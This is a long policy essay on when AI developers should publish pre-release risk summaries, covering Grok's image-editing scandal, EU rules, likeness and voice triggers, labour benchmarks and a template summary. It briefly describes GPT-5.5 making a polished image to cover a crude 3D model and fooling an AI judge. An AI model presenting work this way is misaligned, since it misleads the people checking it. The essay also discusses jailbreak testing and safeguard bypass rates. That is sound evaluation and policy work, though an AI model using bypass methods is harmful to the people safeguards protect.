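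Platforms must also carry out a special risk assessment of any functions with "a critical impact" on their risks, and send the report to the European Commission before deploying them, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Commission proves its case, X will have infringed Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2), according to Advanced Television (2026).

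The DSA rule avoids several problems with the AI laws. It applies to a new feature on a platform, however little computing power went into the model. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harms in the Grok investigation include gender-based violence and damage to people's physical and mental well-being. The platform must also assess the risks before it launches the feature.

This rule has two main weaknesses as a model for a public summary. First, the pre-launch report goes to the Commission, so in December 2025 nobody outside X and the Commission could have known whether X had written one. Second, the platform makes the first judgement about which features have a critical impact. X's three published annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and Vergnolle argues that this omission was legally wrong because each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X's service or a system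 related to it.

Grok's omission from the annual reports should worry supporters of public summaries, because anyone could see it and that didn't prevent the scandal. A publication duty would probably need a fixed date and an explicit list of features, so that a missing document would clearly be a breach and nobody could dispute the duty's scope.

The rule also applies only to the largest platforms. If a small company had offered the same button in an app without a social network, Article 34 wouldn't have required an assessment.

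Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act has also made it illegal in the EU to sell, put into service or use AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can go directly to court.

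On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta whether they had assessed the risk that their app stores, search engine and social networks spread such tools. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU.

The ban is easy to apply to a site that exists to undress people, but harder to apply to a general image tool that nearly always refuses such requests and occasionally fails, as every tool in the cards above does. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, would be a good place to say what failure rate, if any, a general tool may have. A regulator can't enforce such a limit without the kind of test results that a summary would contain.

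### Four candidate triggers and a missing one

The best single trigger is probably the ability to produce a photorealistic likeness of a real person, since most of the five harms depend on it. A developer could test for this by giving the model photos of fifty volunteers, asking for new scenes and checking whether strangers recognise the people in them. Prompting with the names of fifty famous people would also cover models that don't accept photos. Companies often advertise the ability anyway. For example, Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) describes faces that stay consistent with a reference image even as the camera moves.

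The developer would have to run the test with the filters off. Otherwise Sora 2 might have been exempt from publishing a summary because OpenAI blocked it from depicting most real people, and the public would have learned nothing about how well those blocks worked. The drawback is that this trigger would cover nearly every modern image editor, including those made by very small firms.

For audio, the equivalent is the ability to copy a voice from a short sample. The length matters because a criminal can usually find a few seconds of a private person's speech in that person's posts, while hours of clean recordings exist mainly for broadcasters and politicians. A law might set the limit at 30 seconds. The limit should apply to how much audio the model needs, since a firm could otherwise avoid the duty by making users upload two minutes of audio to a model that needs five seconds.

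A trigger based on the model's abilities would also cover functions that a company has built but not yet released. Under such a trigger, Google would have had to explain its concerns about speech editing in a summary for Gemini Omni Flash, and update the summary before enabling the function.

Video length is a poor trigger for a summary. Google's Omni 1.1 Flash, released on 27 August, made clips of up to 10 seconds, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* allowed three per prompt. Omni 1.2 Flash reached 15 seconds ten weeks later. A 12-second threshold would have covered only Omni 1.2 Flash, even though anyone can join two shorter clips. It would also have missed the Grok episode, because those images were stills.

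Realism matters more than length, but it's hard to define without asking people whether they are fooled. Their answers will change as they see more generated video. Realism works better as part of the likeness test, where strangers have to recognise someone, than as a separate trigger.

Volume of output, measured by serving capacity as described earlier, has the opposite fault to likeness because it captures the scale of a service but ignores what the service makes. A site that made five million cartoons of cats a day would have to publish a summary. A volume trigger also needs a companion rule on price. Google has cut the price of Omni 1.2 Flash video by 30%, to $0.07 a second, so the same budget now buys about 43% more video. Users of its Vids editor can make 15-second clips at no extra cost.

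A trigger that combines likeness and volume works better than either alone. A developer would publish a summary if its model passed the likeness or voice test and the service could produce more than a set amount per day. For models with downloadable weights, passing the test would be enough to require a summary. The invented video generator, which makes 20 million clips a day and gets requests for clips of real people, would easily qualify. A music generator that can't imitate a particular singer would not need a summary.

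The combination could still miss the event that caused the Grok scandal, which was a new button. X had offered image generation for more than a year, so an honest summary from 2024 could have been accurate and still have missed what happened at Christmas 2025. The law therefore also needs a short list of product changes that require an update before launch:

- letting users upload or edit photos of other people
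- letting users copy a voice they have uploaded
- removing a block on real people or public figures
- posting results directly to a public feed

This is narrower than the DSA's "critical impact" and leaves less to the company's judgement. A regulator would have to revise it as products change.

| Trigger | Would it have covered Grok's button? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable likeness, tested without filters | Yes, on the model's release | Covers nearly every modern image tool |
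| Voice copied from a short sample | No | Irrelevant to images |
| Length of video | No | Users can join clips |
| Serving capacity | Almost certainly | Ignores what people make |
| Listed product changes | Yes, before the button's launch | Needs regular revision |

### Whether takedown, labels and criminal law fit better

Many people would say that developers shouldn't have to do this paperwork. A person chooses to make a sexual deepfake or a fraudulent call, and the law can punish that person, order websites to delete the material, and require labels so that nobody mistakes it for real. Publishing a summary doesn't remove the material or punish anyone. Writing about the new EU ban, Vergnolle similarly asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has.

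The evidence on takedown is discouraging, though. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for this kind of material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is broad and includes leftover search results and pages that placed a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time.

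The study blames rules that apply only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images. The United States and Britain now require websites to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. Classmates or colleagues can copy a picture in seconds, so it can spread well before even a 48-hour deadline.

Labels do little for these victims, because a viewer who knows that a sexual image is fake can still use it to humiliate the person in it. Labels are more useful against political deception. Google and OpenAI both put an invisible watermark called SynthID in their images or videos, and journalists can check a suspicious clip for it. The watermark doesn't help someone who gets a scam call that imitates their daughter's voice.

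Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that removing content after the harm, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough". She was defending the ban, but her point also applies to public summaries, which can't replace a ban. Shultz and colleagues also found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. The people who run those sites won't publish honest summaries, whatever the law requires.

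A summary is more useful for mainstream tools, which have far more users and whose makers have a reputation and assets to lose. It gives a regulator enforcing the ban a dated statement of what the company knew about its filters, and it makes the company test for the harm before release. This argument is strongest for sexual images and likeness, where a developer can measure failures in advance. It is weaker for fraud and political deception, because a summary could describe consent checks and watermarks but would contain little about how often people are deceived.

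A summary alone probably would not have stopped Grok's button, since the EU already required an assessment and X seems not to have made one. But xAI would have had to state publicly, before Christmas, whether it had tried the button on a photo of a clothed person and what happened. Any user could have checked the answer within a minute of launch.

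## When a model that automates work should trigger a summary

Nobody could check a claim about jobs that quickly, because an office agent's effect on employment depends on decisions its customers make over months or years. People who argue about it also tend to conflate what the model can do, what customers use it for, how jobs change, and how many people lose them.

Suppose a company has six accounts clerks who spend 40% of their time matching invoices to orders, or 2.4 clerks' worth of work. In tests, the agent matches 90% of invoices correctly. If the company uses it for every invoice, it takes over about 2.2 clerks' worth. If checking its matches takes a quarter as long as the clerks took to make them, the company saves about 1.6. The company might then dismiss a clerk, leave a post empty when someone retires, or have all six chase overdue payments, and the laboratory's test result would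 be 90% in every case.

Before release, a developer can measure what its model can do, and its serving capacity limits how much the model can be used. Trial customers can tell the developer a little about how jobs change, although companies that volunteer for trials are probably keener than most, and few reorganise a department within a few weeks. The developer can't measure job losses, because they haven't happened yet.

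### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test models on paid professional work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and the researchers priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage.

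For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from models and human experts. The comparison was not perfectly blind because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In its launch table for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

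Patwardhan and colleagues argue that tests like this can give earlier warning than figures on adoption or productivity, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. This is probably the best argument for including their results in a summary published at release.

A second test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives much lower scores. It uses 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D product models, architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Trained evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

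The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from one of the two organisations behind the index, puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter from early July, gave Fable 5 16.1%, but the index's own leaderboard also has 15.8%.)

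GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the paid tasks in GDPval and 6.3% of those in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and the person setting the task supplies everything the model needs. The Remote Labor Index consists of whole projects, often with visual output that is hard for current models to produce.

The office agent's work is much closer to the tasks in GDPval, but a high score there can still mislead. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that near-perfect scores on either test wouldn't show that AI had automated whole professions, because the tasks are well defined, the model gets one attempt without asking questions, and it needs no knowledge of an employer's policies. They expect a change more like the one programmers have already seen, in which people spend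 less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

Patwardhan and colleagues concede much of this. They left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues, and found that models did worse with less context. A clerk's hardest invoices often require a phone call to a supplier, so the agent's 90% might be a poor guide to how it handles them.

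A third test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It comes closer to real office conditions by including files from unrelated projects. According to Brand and Burnham, the top score in February 2026 was 30%, but the professionals who wrote the tasks revised them to make them harder for models, so the score may understate how well models would do on typical work.

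### Why the scores need care

Human grading is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of the 220 tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. That is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or roughly a year's work for one person. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but a small firm with a bookkeeping agent might not be able to.

Automated grading is cheaper but so far unreliable. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on older models and then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. It could have been misled by projects like one that asked for a 3D model and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to see the problem. However,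 the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a developer compare versions of its own product.

How much effort testers put in also affects the result. In its latest round, the Center for AI Safety gave each project up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5) and a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work. The original tests had a one-hour limit, so part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% could come from better testing. Most of it probably doesn't, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a much longer limit and more software.

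Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model, promotes the model's professional work but gives no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, found that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test adapted from GDPval. The gap was about 45 Elo points, which means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. OpenAI may have dropped GDPval for an innocent reason, such as scores nearing the maximum, but customers who had followed the score from model to model could no longer do so.

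### What developers learn after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can see what people ask it to do. Anthropic publishes such data in its Economic Index, which uses software to classify samples of conversations with its model Claude. The index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together.

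In September 2025, Anthropic reported automation in 77% of business use through its programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, compared with about 50% of use in its ordinary chat product. Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation rose slightly in both between November and February. Use can therefore become less automated while models become more capable.

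The product makes a large difference too. According to the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), people writing a blog post typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times in its chat and office products, but prompt it only once in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. Some of the difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

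Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of those (about 4% of everyone surveyed) blamed AI. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women, so few clerks are likely to have answered.

Developers' usage records are the strongest reason to ask them for anything about work, because no statistical agency has records on this scale. But the records don't show what happened to the workers. A request for the office agent to reconcile 500 invoices looks the same whether it comes from a clerk working through a backlog or from a manager who has just dismissed the clerk.

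AI research is a partial exception, because the developer is also the employer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic now also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. A developer could compare a figure like this with its own hiring, which it can't do for a customer's accounts department. Clerks would still learn very little from the result, since few employers resemble an AI laboratory.

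Little of this research reaches the documents that accompany a release, such as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Who would have to report

The proposal closest to a public summary of a model's effects on labour is Katya Klinova and Stephanie Bell's *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, which would require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs they had created or eliminated, and whether they had made jobs better or worse in pay and quality. Regulators could then reward AI that makes workers more productive, and tax AI that cuts wage bills without raising productivity much. Klinova and Bell hope that this, together with public pressure, would lead companies to anticipate the effects of products still in development and change the products accordingly.

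They argue that the usual alternatives come too late. Retraining can't keep up if technology removes tasks faster than it creates them, and automation that brings only small gains leaves little to redistribute. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but their main measure counts jobs after automation has happened. To calculate it, the laboratory that built the office agent would need staffing records from thousands of customers and an estimate of how many people each would have employed without the agent.

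Congress has mostly sought reports from employers and public agencies instead. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and other job effects to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. The department would publish the combined results.

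This was one of six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced in the year to 15 March 2026. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, groups their aims into collecting better data and supporting training. One bill would set up an Economy of the Future Commission, and another is called the AI Workforce Training Act. The review doesn't mention any duty on developers to publish something before a release. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers AI is likely to displace, which is a problem for Klinova and Bell's proposal as much as for the bills.

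### Should developers have to forecast job losses?

A law could go further and require developers to predict, before release, how many people a model will put out of work. This would make sense only if developers can make a meaningful forecast, are better placed to do so than employers or statistical agencies, and would produce a forecast people could use.

To forecast job losses, the laboratory would have to estimate how many employers will adopt the agent, how much time it will save, and how much of that time employers will turn into job cuts. In a hypothetical country with 2 million clerks, the agent might reach 5% to 40% of them and save 10% to 30% of their time, and employers might turn 10% to 80% of the saved time into job cuts. Multiplying the low figures gives 1,000 lost jobs, and multiplying the high ones gives 192,000.

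Better testing would narrow this range only a little. Even if the laboratory knew that the agent saved exactly 20% of a clerk's time, the forecast would still run from 2,000 to 128,000, because most of the uncertainty is about employers. The laboratory would also have to guess what its competitors will release. If a rival launches a similar agent a month later, many of the same clerks could lose their jobs whether or not the laboratory releases its own.

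Economists have trouble determining whether AI caused a change in employment, even after the change has happened. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who returned to the subject in August 2026, link AI to weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. Others point to remote work.

The remote-work explanation is hard to rule out because the two causes affect many of the same jobs. The jobs most exposed to AI are computer jobs, so people can often do them from home. A company whose experienced staff are at home may find it harder to train beginners and hire fewer of them. If hiring of beginners fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 5% elsewhere, either cause could explain the 15-point gap. To separate the causes, researchers would want to study jobs that people can do from home but AI can't help with, and there aren't many. If economists with years of employment data still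 disagree, a developer is unlikely to predict a model's effect on hiring correctly in advance.

Developers, employers and statistical agencies each know different things about a model's effect on jobs. The developer knows what the model can do and, later, what people use it for. Employers know whom they dismissed, though not always why, and they may have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or to avoid mentioning it. Statistical agencies can see total employment, but only after a delay and without knowing which software each employer uses. A count of layoffs would also miss the pattern among young workers if it comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

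A clerk deciding whether to retrain could use the fact that an AI agent matches 90% of routine invoices but settles only 15% of disputes with suppliers. A forecast of between 1,000 and 192,000 lost jobs wouldn't help her decide. A union could use the agent's success rates in negotiations over a pilot, and a statistical agency could use them to decide which occupations to survey more often.

The best defense of requiring a forecast is that it would make executives think about jobs before a launch, much as Klinova and Bell intend. I doubt it would, because a company could easily write that the effects are uncertain and depend on customers, which would usually be true. Developers would find it harder to rely on a stock paragraph if they had to publish test results by type of task and, some months later, usage figures.

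The case for a labour summary therefore doesn't depend on predicting unemployment, but it is weaker than the case for a media summary. A summary of a video generator's failures describes harm directly, whereas readers would have to work out the harm from an office agent's success rate, and that success could be good for most people, including many clerks.

### Setting a trigger on success and cost

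A success rate alone is a poor trigger, because whether an employer will use an agent also depends on its cost. Suppose a batch of invoices takes $30 of a clerk's time. The agent costs $2 to run, a clerk needs $5 of time to check the result, and if the agent has failed, the clerk redoes the whole batch. The average cost per batch is:

running cost + checking cost + (failure rate × cost of a person doing the work)

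With a 50% success rate, this comes to $2 + $5 + $15, or $22. The agent is worth using once its success rate passes 7/30, or about 23%. A trigger set at 50% would miss agents that were already saving employers money. Patwardhan and colleagues used a similar approach in some of their GDPval estimates, in which an expert tries the model first and does the task if the output isn't good enough.

The formula assumes that the clerk notices every failure. If one batch in 50 contains an unnoticed error that costs the company $400, the average cost per batch rises by $8, which cancels the $8 saving. A developer can estimate how often its agent makes hard-to-spot mistakes, but customers know much more about what those mistakes cost.

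Mazeika and colleagues measure "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects in their study if a client always uses the cheapest method that works. The measure combines quality and price, which would be useful in a legal trigger, but it has a gap. If an AI fails at a project, the formula includes only the freelancer's price, not what the client spent on the failed attempt.

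If the projects Fable 5 completed successfully were typical in price, its 15.8% success rate means an average attempt produced about $100 of acceptable work. The testers allowed up to $150 in spending per attempt. Many projects may have used much less, but a client who paid the full $150 every time would have lost money. A legal test should therefore count failed attempts and the time spent checking the work.

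Developers can measure what their models cost to run, but outsiders often can't. Patwardhan and colleagues had no cost estimates for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models they tested. A regulator would have to ask developers for the figures or use published prices, and repeat the calculation when prices fell. An agent too expensive to replace any clerical work in January might pass the test in June without any change to the model.

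### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the threshold. If a law covered any model that succeeded on at least half of its tasks, GPT-5.5's developer would have to publish a summary if the tasks came from GDPval, but not if they came from the Remote Labor Index. Results can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%, while Artificial Analysis's own version of what appears to be the same benchmark gives them 69% and 60%. A developer allowed to choose between these versions could avoid publishing by using the one with lower scores.

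Small samples also make scores imprecise. GDPval has about 30 tasks for each occupation, so a measured success rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. With 200 tasks, the range would narrow to between 43% and 57%. Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index is consistent with 38 successes out of 240, which could reflect a true rate between 12% and 21%. Someone would have to decide in advance how to treat models near the threshold, and the simplest rule is to require summaries for them.

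Named benchmarks also go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks ask for things like an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, which are easier now that models can look up what happened. Developers can also train on public tasks, a risk the Remote Labor Index reduces by keeping 230 of its projects private.

A law would do better to have a statistical agency or independent tester collect tasks from paid work in each listed occupation, keep most of them private and replace some every year. This would cost money, but the same tasks would work for every developer. They could also include some of the awkward work GDPval leaves out, such as invoices with missing information that the agent has to ask about.

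A trigger based on the length of tasks a model can complete might work for coding but not for work in general. In a study of its users, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where models finished some digital art in minutes and failed at short jobs such as transcribing music.

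The share of use that is automated reflects what customers do, but nobody knows it before release, and it varies between products that run on the same model. It would work better as a reason to update a summary. If customers mostly worked alongside the office agent at launch but were handing it whole tasks a year later, the original summary would no longer describe how they used it.

A trigger could also rely on the developer's advertising. A developer that told customers its agent could replace an accounts team would have to publish the evidence. This rule would be easy to enforce, since anyone can read an advertisement, but companies would quickly learn to write "supports your team" instead. It would be useful mainly as a backup to cover small firms that never ran the official test.

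| Trigger | Can the developer know before release? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success on sampled paid tasks, at a total cost below wages | Yes | Human grading is expensive |
| Score on a named benchmark | Yes | Results depend on the benchmark and who runs it |
| Length of task completed | Yes | Doesn't track difficulty in all kinds of work |
| Share of use that is automated | No | Varies between products that use the same model |
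| Claims that the model replaces staff | Yes | Companies can reword them |
| Jobs lost | No | Nobody can reliably identify the cause |

Of these, the best main trigger seems to be success on sampled tasks at a total cost below the wages for the same work. It should apply to each occupation separately, since an agent that does most of a bookkeeper's tasks but none of a nurse's would score poorly on average. Also requiring a minimum serving capacity would exempt experiments that only a few companies could use.

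Judging by GDPval, the leading general models would probably all pass this test for some occupations, so the test would do little to change which of the largest laboratories had to publish. It would matter more for cheap, specialised agents from smaller firms, which might never appear on a list of frontier models.

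## What the summary should contain

A mid-sized firm that had never written a system card would need to know exactly what to write once a trigger applied to it. The Model Report, which developers who follow the European Commission's code give to the AI Office, is a better starting point than SB 53's four summaries, which leave almost all of the content to the company. The Model Report's drafters had to work out what an outsider needs to know to judge a release. Legislators would then have to decide which parts would be useful to the public and safe for developers to publish.

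### From the regulator's report to a public summary

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the code set out the Model Report's contents: the model and its expected use, the reasons for going ahead, the evidence on risks and safeguards, outside evaluators' reports, and any developments that change the risks from AI more widely. Measure 7.6 covers updates to the report.

Developers also describe how they protect the model's weights from theft, how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, and any new technique that makes training much more efficient. These parts should not be public, because they would mostly interest thieves and competitors and would tell a customer choosing an office agent little. Most of the rest could go into a public summary with ten fields.

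| Field | EU Model Report | Public summary | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version assessed | 7.1: each version and how its safeguards differ | Name, test dates, later changes | Architecture and training methods |
| Expected uses and volume | 7.1 and 7.3: expected use and the assumptions behind it | Main uses; volume as a range | Exact volumes |
| Harms considered and set aside | 7.3: how the developer identified risks | Every harm the law names, with a reason for any not tested | Detailed attack scenarios |
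| Tests | 7.3: how the developer ran and scored them | Number of items, definition of failure, testers' effort | The prompts themselves |
| Results with and without safeguards | 7.3: a comparison of the two | Both figures | Methods that beat the safeguards |
| Outside evaluators | 7.4: their reports, or why there are none | Names, access, time, findings | Confidential parts of their reports |
| Residual risk | 7.3: probability and severity | An estimate with a range | Workings for severe risks |
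| Reasons for release | 7.2: why the risk is acceptable and how the company decided | The limit, the margin, who decided and when | Internal papers |
| What would reverse the decision | 7.2: when the justification would fail | Measurable conditions and the response | Conditions that would help attackers |
| Changes since the last version | 7.6: a log of changes | Old and new results on the same tests | Details of fixes to safeguards |

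*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is useful for deciding which details to include. It lists 28 criteria for reporting a test of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, such as how many items the test contained and which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues think the list would be fairly easy to extend to other risks.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that presents the same test record in one form for researchers and in another, in plain language, for regulators and other non-specialists. The plain version always states what each test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. When the researchers applied the tool to about 50,000 combinations of a model and a test measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result,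 the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them. If a law left the details to developers, their summaries would probably have the same gaps.

### What the developer assessed

The summary should start with the exact version tested, the dates of the tests and anything the developer changed afterwards. Readers could then spot cases like GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safeguards OpenAI had tested on older models. The dates are easy to provide. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the assessment period at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the use of AI agents inside four companies.

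The summary should next give expected uses and volume, because a failure rate means little without the number of requests. The EU code calls for expected uses but not volume. Companies may consider exact volumes a trade secret, but a range would be enough. If 0.1% of requests seek banned clips and 4% of those get through, a range of 10 to 30 million clips a day gives 400 to 1,200 banned clips a day. That estimate is rough, but it can distinguish hundreds of banned clips from tens of thousands.

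This field should also cover use inside the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose whether their internal models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A one-word answer would have been very useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Other details can go to officials. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues offer a single reporting standard to satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. They intend its indicators of insider threats mainly for regulators.

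The summary should list every harm the law names, with either a test result or a reason for not testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 75% for disclosing its risks, but suggested that it also explain how the company selected them and which others it considered. Without this, readers can't tell a harm the developer ruled out from one it never thought about.

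Legislators, not developers, should write the list of harms that the summary must cover. If developers write it, OpenAI could keep counting fabricated depictions of real people in an "other" category, as it did for its latest image models. A developer that didn't test for a listed harm should need only one sentence to explain why. For example, a video firm might write that it didn't test for help with weapons because its model can't produce readable text in a clip, and anyone with an account could check that.

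### Tests and results

For each test, the developer should give the number of items, what counted as a failure and how hard the testers tried. The definition of failure can change the result substantially. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attempts to make models misbehave and compared eight ways of judging harmfulness on the same outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the reported success rate of the attacks and, in one comparison, which model looked safer. The experiment covered only two models and English text prompts, but image filters seem at least as prone to this problem, since people disagree about what counts as nudity.

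A developer that departs from a test's usual format should also include a sentence on how this could affect the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories that had models pick one correct answer from several. When SecureBio, the test's creator, later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not that the easier version might hide an improvement.

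Scores also need a point of comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. On one test, though, the experts had faced a harder version. For the office agent, the obvious comparison is how often reviewers accept an experienced clerk's work without correcting it.

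Testing effort is harder to summarise. The code calls for testers as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. But hours alone can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute built its jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in a tiny fraction of the time OpenAI's testers spent. So the summary should also give the number of attempts per prompt and say whether testers could retrain the model or switch off its filters.

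The summary should report results both with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only the safeguarded results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past the safeguards. The unsafeguarded results are also the ones that matter if the weights leak. The developer can publish both sets of results without publishing the prompts that bypassed the safeguards.

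The summary should name any outside evaluators and state which version of the model they used, how long they had, whether they could turn off the safeguards and whether they could publish without the company's approval. A name alone doesn't show how much access they had. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies use them, but "METR tested the model" would be equally accurate if METR had spent an afternoon with the public version. The right to publish without approval matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. A developer that used no outside evaluators should have to write "none" and explain why, as the EU code already requires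 in the Model Report.

### The decision and what would undo it

The summary should give residual risk as a number wherever the developer can estimate one. The code also allows words such as "moderate", and for rare catastrophes a word may be all that anyone can honestly offer. But a video firm can give a number, and without one, Google's "low violation rates" for Veo 2 could mean ten harmful clips a day or ten thousand.

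The most important field is the developer's reasons for release, which SB 53's summaries omit. Under the EU code, a developer that is running late can delay its full Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. The test details can come later. The public version should contain the limit the developer set, how close the estimate came to it, who approved the release and when. McCaslin and colleagues would add any notable disagreement about what the results meant and how long the company allowed for interpreting them before deployment. Readers should know, for example, if a model launched one day after its final test result.

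The developer should then state what would change its mind, as it must in the Model Report. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave such concrete conditions. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption fails, and a public summary could work similarly. "We will review our position if risks increase" doesn't commit the company to anything. A useful condition includes a number, a way to measure it and an action with a deadline.

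The last field compares the release with the previous version. The code requires a log of what the developer changed and why, with a version number and date. The most useful comparison for the public is old and new results on the same tests, with an explanation for any test the developer has dropped. With this requirement, OpenAI could still have left GDPval out of its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, but it would have had to give a reason.

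The code also requires developers to finish updating a report before a deliberate change reaches the market, and to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating every 90 days for internal use, though they worry that frequent updates could encourage companies to rush. Six months seems reasonable for a public summary, as long as product changes like Grok's button require an immediate update.

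### A specimen for the video generator

The earlier arithmetic for the video generator assumed that its filters stop 99% of attempts to make sexual clips of real people. Suppose the firm now tests them and the filters do worse. Its summary for this one harm might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version assessed | Version 2.0, tested 2–27 February; no changes since |
| Expected uses and volume | Short clips from text or uploaded photos; about 20 million a day |
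| Harm | Sexual clips of real people without their consent; the firm reports other harms separately |
| Tests | 300 prompts using photos of 50 volunteers, one attempt each; a miss is any clip that shows a volunteer nude or in a sexual act |
| Results | Filters off: 200 banned clips. Filters on: 12 (4%; range 2.3% to 6.9%) |
| Outside evaluators | A university laboratory used the public version for five days; no access with filters off |
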